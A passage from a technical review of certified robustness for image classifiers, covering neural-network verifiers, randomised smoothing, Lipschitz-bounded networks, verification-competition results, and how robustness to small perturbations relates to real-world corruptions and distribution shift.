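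Researchers obtain certificates in three main ways. Verifiers analyse an existing network. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how far a change in the input can move their scores.

### Bounds and cases

A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as a norm ball, and works out which scores the network can produce there. A network with two hidden neurons, adapted from the running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), illustrates the method. Its input is a single number x. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x) and the other computes b = ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 1.5 − a − b, and the classifier answers "safe" whenever the score is positive. At x = 0 the score is 1.5, so the answer is "safe". The verifier must determine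 whether the answer stays the same for every x between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. So a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b.
3. The score therefore lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5.

The lower limit is negative, so this calculation does not prove that the answer stays the same. In fact the answer never changes. Because x cannot be positive and negative at once, at least one of the two neurons always outputs zero, and the lowest score the network can produce is 0.5. The calculated limit is too low because interval bounds treat a and b as independent. The error grows with depth, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. If each of ten layers doubled the excess width, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide.

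Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost information.

- If x lies between 0 and 1, then b = 0 and a is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If x lies between −1 and 0, then a = 0 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5.

Together the two cases cover every permitted input, which completes the proof.

Linear bound propagation, a tighter method, bounds each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed limits, which makes the split unnecessary in this example. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds sum to 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The bounds are still loose in places. At x = 0, each is 0.5, although both neurons output zero. In a deep network such gaps accumulate, and the verifier eventually has to split.

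Most leading verifiers combine linear bounds with case splits in a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds for the whole region. If these are too loose, they pick a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it outputs zero, and compute tighter bounds for each. They drop any case the bounds settle and split the rest again. Many verifiers run an attack first, because finding one adversarial example ends the search.

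### Why exact proof can take so long

Verifying a network with n ReLU neurons can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this growth as one reason general-purpose solvers fail on large networks.

Katz and colleagues showed that the difficulty lies in the problem and not only in the solvers. Verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also solve a vast family of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows such a method for any of them. The reason is that ReLU neurons can express logic. Consider a puzzle in which the solver must set many variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "A or B or not C" then becomes

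1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. A network can compute every clause with one neuron each and add up the results, while a few more neurons rule out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Some input brings the total up to the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

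NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, delays splitting for as long as it can, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the neurons. It proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that later tools also gained from choosing which case to examine next, which Reluplex did not do.

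### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's insides. It works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the picture, and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Answer with the most frequent label.

The whole procedure counts as a new, smoothed classifier. Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

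R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.64. This form assumes that all the other votes go to the runner-up. The full formula replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. If the runner-up gets only 5% of the votes, the radius rises to 0.73.

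The theorem holds because a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the two clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that network, a shift of 0.3 lowers the winner's share only from 90% to 75%. A shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

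The guarantee requires extra computation and has a small chance of being wrong. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the winning label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.867, which cuts the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is no more than 1.23, and 100,000 agreeing copies raise it only to 1.91. At this level of confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. The operator also has to hold a vote on every new picture, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it.

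More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With noise of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues achieved 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet in 2019. With σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

These radii are small for a perturbation spread over a whole image. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation that changes every value by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 12, which is 24 times as large. A radius of 0.5 is more useful against an attacker who can alter only a few pixels.

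### A limit on amplification

If two pictures lie an L2 distance d apart, their lists of scores lie at most L × d apart, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The gap between the two highest scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 × L × d. The answer therefore cannot change while d is below

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

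With a score margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is about 0.35. One run of the network produces both the answer and the certificate, so this method is fast enough to certify inputs during use.

It is hard to know L and keep it small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 that limit is 1,024, which shrinks the radius in this example to 0.0003. Designers therefore hold each layer's constant to 1. One way is to compute a layer's weights with a formula that always turns freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. Training must also reward large margins, because a network with a constant of 1 can still have a certified radius close to zero for every picture.

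A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-56, a standard network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit. If p is the winner's share of the vote, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. But smoothing can be applied to any network, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has to be designed and trained as one. Most large models that take pictures and text are transformers. Their core operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. Researchers have proposed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues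 know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it fails to decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, or set of related problems, scores 100. They run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the time limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours.

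*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, won with 1,567 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430 and PyRAT third with 1,228.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field was larger a year later, with 13 tools competing on 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points out of 2,400. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came a close second with 2,279 points.

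The benchmarks contain networks and properties that their proposers thought a verifier might handle, and many of the networks are small. A success rate of 94% on these benchmarks therefore does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight conditions |
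| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 5% to 40% on 2 to 16 inputs |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 on every value |
| VGGNet16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | from a single pixel to all of them |

The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. Their budget is 1/255, whereas researchers normally use 8/255 to test adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. VGGNet16 is of a realistic size, but its benchmark has only 18 problems, and in some of them very few pixels can change. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, since another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs.

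Verifiers can therefore handle large changes to a few inputs or tiny changes to thousands, but rarely large changes to thousands. This limit matters less for sensor readings than for images. The networks in the aircraft-maintenance benchmark predict how long a component will last from a series of sensor measurements, and a fault could plausibly cause a 40% error in a few of them. The attack by Roy and colleagues on heat-exchanger models similarly altered three of 102 inputs.

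Many proofs depend on splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, tries an attack and then line-based bounds, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although part of that gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple settled no instances.

### Certified accuracy

One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained to be easy to verify. He added interval bounds to the loss, which favours weights that keep those bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

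| Test and budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

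TinyImageNet has 200 classes of pictures 64 pixels wide, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

At 8/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than half the 75% that adversarial training achieves against known attacks. The certified network also misclassifies 43% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 6% for the record-holding adversarially trained network. If the same ratio held for medical scans, a hospital that required certificates at 8/255 would have to accept about seven times as many errors on unaltered scans. The loss of accuracy is much smaller at 2/255.

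The undecided pictures make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the normal network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%, so either could be more robust. The undecided cases across the six networks took more than 800 hours of computation. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if verifiers cannot confirm the result in a reasonable time.

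More training data would help, but steady gains appear to require exponentially more of it. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

### Stability and correctness

A robustness certificate shows only that an answer is stable, but verifiers can sometimes prove more, because they accept any property that can be written as limits on the inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues proved that the collision-avoidance networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The aircraft-maintenance benchmark includes rules that the predicted lifetime must fall within an expected range under given conditions. In a benchmark from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the verifier checks how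 badly those settings could violate physical constraints, such as the balance of power at each junction.

Proving one of these properties bears on correctness, because an engineer knows in advance that any right answer must satisfy it. Surrogate models often have such properties, which come from physics. Nobody can define a tumour as a set of limits on pixel values, so for diagnostic images a verifier can usually prove only that the answer stays the same close to an image that somebody has already labelled. Some certificates extend beyond norm balls to rotation, brightness and other natural changes, but these too show only stability.

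### When the proof is wrong

Proofs about networks normally assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every step. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses this discrepancy in a three-step attack on networks that an exact verifier had approved.

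1. Take a test picture on which the verifier has proved the network robust, and darken it until the verifier can only just prove this.
2. Use the verifier's own solver to find the perturbed picture within the budget that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixel values, staying within the budget, until the network gives a wrong label.

They tried the attack on 32 pictures from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and ran the network in five ways. The attack succeeded on 6 to 25 pictures, depending on how the network was run. The highest figure came from a fast convolution method with unusually large rounding errors. On MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on 1 to 7 out of 32.

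This result shows that someone who can choose the input may be able to break an exact proof. It does not suggest that most certificates are false, because these pictures were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Jia and Rinard suggest two remedies. A verifier could widen every neuron's range to allow for the largest possible rounding error, although this makes the proof harder and the error is difficult to estimate. Alternatively, designers could restrict weights and neuron outputs to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding always gives the same result.

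The competition ran into the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Under the looser rule, wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property on a fixed reference system, with no tolerance.

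Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. For instance, Agate had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

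The counts may also miss some false proofs, because in most cases the organisers learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers. One converts 100 logic puzzles into networks, half with a solution and half without. Another contains counterexamples placed where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them, so the organisers know that any proof claimed for those cases is false.

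Programs that issue Lipschitz certificates have similar faults. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code for one such method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common shortcut for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops the calculation early divides by too small a number and certifies too large a radius.

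An engineer would not have to trust a verifier as much if it produced a proof that a short, independent program could check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Settling for a high probability

An operator who cannot get a proof can ask for probabilistic robustness instead. Under the usual definition, given by Mu and Lim (2025) in *Get Global Guarantees*, a network is probabilistically robust at an input if a perturbation drawn at random from the norm ball causes a wrong answer with probability at most κ, the tolerance.

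Estimating the error rate under random perturbations takes only repeated runs of the network. Suppose the network answers correctly under all n random perturbations tested. If the true error rate were above the tolerance κ, the chance of this result would be less than (1 − κ)ⁿ. Once (1 − κ)ⁿ falls below a chosen level α, the operator can be confident that the error rate is within the tolerance.

- For κ = 1% and α = 1%, 459 draws are enough.
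- For an error rate of one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million draws.
- For one in a billion, the rate that the National Academies committee gives as a common requirement for safety-critical systems, it takes about 4.6 billion draws for a single input.

None of these numbers depends on the size of the network or the number of inputs, and the tester does not need the weights, so the method works on networks far too large for a verifier. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, switches to a related statistical method when a network is too large for exact analysis.

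Mu and Lim object that the result depends on two numbers, κ and α, that someone must choose and justify, and that the resulting statement (a probability about a probability) is hard to interpret. They propose a measure based on hypothesis tests instead.

Probabilistic robustness gives little protection against an attacker. A test of it covers only typical perturbations, so a network can pass even if every input has an adversarial example close to it. Smoothing also relies on random noise, but its theorem covers every perturbation within the radius, including one an attacker has computed.

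The estimate also holds only for the distribution that the tester samples. Real disturbances are seldom spread evenly over a norm ball, because a scanner's noise has its own pattern and a worn sensor tends to drift in one direction. An engineer who has measured such errors can draw perturbations from their actual distribution to estimate how often ordinary faults will change the network's answer.

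## Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to larger real-world changes

Ordinary disturbances differ from adversarial perturbations in size as well as in pattern. If a change of exposure brightens a picture by 20% of its range, every pixel value rises by 51 steps out of 255, which is over six times a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 51 times a budget of 1/255. For a picture with 150,528 values, scaled from 0 to 1, the change has an L2 norm of about 78. This is about 120 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier example of randomised smoothing, so that certificate does not cover the brightened picture.

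Moving an image slightly can also change its pixel values by a large amount. If a sharp edge between black and white runs from the top of a picture to the bottom, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes a whole column of values by the full range, which is about 32 times 8/255. The column holds 672 values, so the change has an L2 norm of about 26.

Robust accuracy and certificates at the usual budgets therefore do not directly show how a network handles such changes. Robustness could still carry over if whatever makes a network resist small perturbations also helps it with larger ones.

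### What a norm can and cannot describe

Enlarging the norm ball to include ordinary changes does not work, because the norm of a perturbation does not indicate whether it changes which object the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one with a norm of 22. Both perturbations are smaller than the one-pixel shift above and about a quarter of the size of the brightening. A ball large enough to include the brightened picture would also include pictures of other objects, so no single label could be correct for all of them.

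Larger changes fall into several kinds, and a norm suits few of them.

| Kind of change | Examples | Can a norm describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | noise, blur, fog, compression, brightness | Only random noise, through its typical length |
| Geometric change | shift, rotation, new viewpoint | No, but an angle or a distance can |
| Patch or object | sticker, watermark, dead camera pixel | Partly, by counting the altered pixels |
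| Change of meaning | a 3 redrawn as a 5 | No, and the right answer changes too |
| Distribution shift | new camera, new place, new way of collecting pictures | No, because there is no original picture to measure from |

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls any change that preserves the true label "safe", even if its norm is large. Researchers have built other distance measures to match human judgements of similarity, including neural networks trained on such judgements. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure placed every picture closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label, one could classify a new picture correctly just by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

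### The argument that small and large errors are linked

The case for a link starts from a flat decision boundary. Gilmer et al., in their 2019 paper on test error in noise, consider a picture at an L2 distance d from such a boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Most of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. Only the part at right angles to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. If the noisy picture crosses the boundary with probability μ, then

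d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution. Unlike the similar formula for randomised smoothing, this one gives the distance to the network's own nearest error, and only if the boundary is flat.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original picture. The noise has a typical length of 39 for a picture with 150,528 values, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy picture. On this account, adversarial examples do not require an odd boundary, because a network that makes even occasional errors in heavy noise must also have errors very close to the original picture. Moving those errors away would require almost perfect accuracy in noise. With σ = 0.6, for example, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away, a distance at which people still see almost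 no change in an ImageNet picture.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Gilmer et al. checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave 1% errors and compared the predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. The two distances were close for most pictures. They differed most for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", which implies an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, so the noise error rate for one label can poorly predict the distance to the nearest error overall.

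A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps errors farthest away. The theorem covers distances from noisy pictures, not from the clean original, but it means nobody can move errors far from noisy pictures without also reducing the error rate in noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training achieved most of its gain around noisy pictures by reducing that error rate.

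The assumption that decision boundaries are flat fails badly for the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. The network resists small changes to every pixel but handles larger random noise worse than an ordinary network does. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy is 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. When random pixels turn black or white, its accuracy is 28%, compared with 81%. Handwritten digits are nearly all black or white, so a network can resist small perturbations by rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding does not help when noise pushes a pixel past the halfway point.

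The link also means that researchers can easily test a defence by measuring the model's accuracy in Gaussian noise. Gilmer et al. tried several published ImageNet defences that hid the gradient without moving the decision boundary, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved this accuracy.

### How robust networks do on corrupted pictures

Gaussian noise is the natural corruption most like a norm-bounded perturbation, since it makes a small, independent change to each pixel. To test a wider range of corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet test images. The benchmark's score is the average over these corruptions, not the worst case. They found that better networks made fewer errors on corrupted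 images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the extra errors caused by corruption did not fall.

Gilmer et al. ran the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark on an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network and a network trained on mild random noise. These are some of the results, averaged over the five severity levels.

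| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training carries over well to noise and to some kinds of blur, but not to fog or low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast change, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. This is probably because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the network has learned to ignore small differences. The overall average does not show this variation, and which network has the higher average depends on the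 mix of corruptions tested. Training on random noise did slightly better overall than adversarial training, and it takes much less computation because it doesn't require generating attacks.

Conversely, a defence that fails against attackers can still help a network cope with ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a training method called adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of small pictures that slowly tilt, blur or brighten, the network with this defence changed its answer between frames about 41% less often than the same network without it.

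Small details of a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of training. A network trained on noise classified 57% of the noisiest ImageNet pictures correctly when Gilmer et al. added the noise in memory. Its accuracy fell to 10% on the published versions in ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occluded objects, shifts or rotations, so a good score is weak evidence of robustness to geometric changes or patches.

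More recent results on medical images show a larger gain in accuracy on corrupted images and a larger loss on clean ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with TRADES, an adversarial training method, at a budget of 4/255 on five datasets of images shrunk to 32 pixels across, then tested them on corrupted versions of the same datasets. On retinal scans, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.9% to 72.6% but raised accuracy on corrupted ones from 27.7% to 60.9%. On tissue slides, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% and corrupted accuracy rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except the chest X-rays for pneumonia.

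Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often pictures are corrupted. On the retinal scans, it loses 10.3 points of accuracy on clean pictures and gains 33.2 on corrupted ones, so it reduces total errors once more than about 24% of pictures are corrupted. For the tissue slides, the threshold is 37%. A well-run clinic would hope to see far fewer damaged scans than that. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not compare adversarial training with training directly on blurred or noisy pictures, which might have closed much of the gap with less loss of accuracy on clean ones.

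### Photographs that nobody altered

In every test described so far, a computer damaged a good picture. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to such changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One of the new test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, but every network does worse on ImageNetV2.

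More accurate networks do better on almost any test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set)

Effective robustness is how much more accurate a network is on the new set than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the old set. If ordinary networks that score 70% on the old set typically score 58% on the new one, a network that scores 70% and 60% has an effective robustness of two points. A network can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which is how much a training method raises accuracy on the new set compared with training the same network normally.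 A useful method has to raise both effective and relative robustness.

The correlation between effective robustness to norm-bounded attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, so one says nothing about the other. For artificial corruptions the correlation was 0.24. Adversarial training did help with some other natural shifts:

- Between neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, however, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the undefended networks still got more frames right.
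- On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, the best adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. A painting keeps an object's outline but loses much of its fine texture, so a network that relies less on fine patterns could be expected to do better.

Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural changes, and not every large dataset helped. The best network trained this way reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5. Three years later, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks and again found that pretraining on more data helped with natural changes. It also found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes among networks of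 the same design. Both comparisons predate the record-holding robust networks of 2024, which lose less ordinary accuracy and might do better.

A network's good result on one shift may not hold for a stronger version of it. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one network can outperform another at one degree of a shift but do worse when the shift is only slightly stronger. An engineer who tests a detector in light rain therefore learns less than it might seem about how it will perform in heavy rain.

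### Misleading cues in the training data

Adversarial training can even make a network perform worse under distribution shift. Suppose most photographs of waterbirds in a training set have water behind the bird. The background then predicts the label but doesn't determine it, and a network that relies on the background will misclassify a duck in a field. Researchers call a cue like the background spurious and call the bird itself the core feature.

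Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training in the L2 norm made a simple linear model rely more on spurious features. In the L-infinity norm, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. Scale matters because the attacker can change every feature by the same amount. For example, if the bird in a photo shifts one measurement by 1 toward the right label and the background shifts another by 3, an attacker who can move each measurement by 0.5 removes half of the bird's signal but only a sixth of the background's. Training against this attacker makes the background look like the more dependable cue.

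The effect is not universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed linear classifiers that learn from perturbed data. When the spurious cue was only moderately reliable, L-infinity perturbations reduced the classifier's dependence on it in most cases. When the cue was right nearly all the time, the perturbations helped only if the core feature was easy to learn. Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theory. Real images do not come with labels that separate core features from spurious ones, so an operator would usually have to test on data where the spurious cue no longer holds to find out which case applies.

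### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

A robust network gives the same answer throughout a norm ball, which is an error if the correct answer changes inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases on MNIST. For each digit, they searched the training set for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the perturbation budget. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of their human judges agreed on a new label. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, this automated method succeeded for 37% of digits, and alterations made by hand succeeded for 88%.

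They then tested these digits on a network certified at that budget. For 87% of test digits, the certificates proved that the network would keep the original label under any permitted change. The network agreed with the human judges on only 60% of the program's digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proofs were sound, but the budget was large enough to turn one digit into another, so they could guarantee a label that was no longer correct. Networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks did worse on this test, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

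A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times 8/255, so these figures do not carry over to networks for photographs, though Bartoldson and colleagues found some invalid pictures at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations, and they expected the same fault on other tasks once networks became that robust there. Raising the budget until it covers real-world changes would therefore introduce a new kind of error, which could be the more dangerous kind in uses where the correct answer can depend on a faint mark.

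### Models that take pictures and text

Most of these comparisons used classifiers from 2020 or earlier. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about pictures, with up to 30 billion weights. They applied 49 kinds of change, most at three strengths, and measured how much accuracy fell on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The averages below are for nine of the models on MMBench, the set whose answers depend more on the picture. With unaltered pictures, the models answered 85% to 91% of its questions correctly.

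| Change | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Picture turned upside down | 10.3 points |

The size of a change, whether judged by eye or measured by a norm, predicted its effect poorly. Strong darkening changes the value of nearly every pixel by a large amount but did little harm, whereas a mild blur that shuffles nearby pixels did five times as much. Mild blur even did more harm than strong blur of the same type. The worst losses, up to 34 points, came from changes such as enlarging a picture by resampling, a routine step in many image-processing systems. Removing the picture lowered scores by about 47 points on average, so the worst resampling destroyed about two thirds of the benefit of seeing it.

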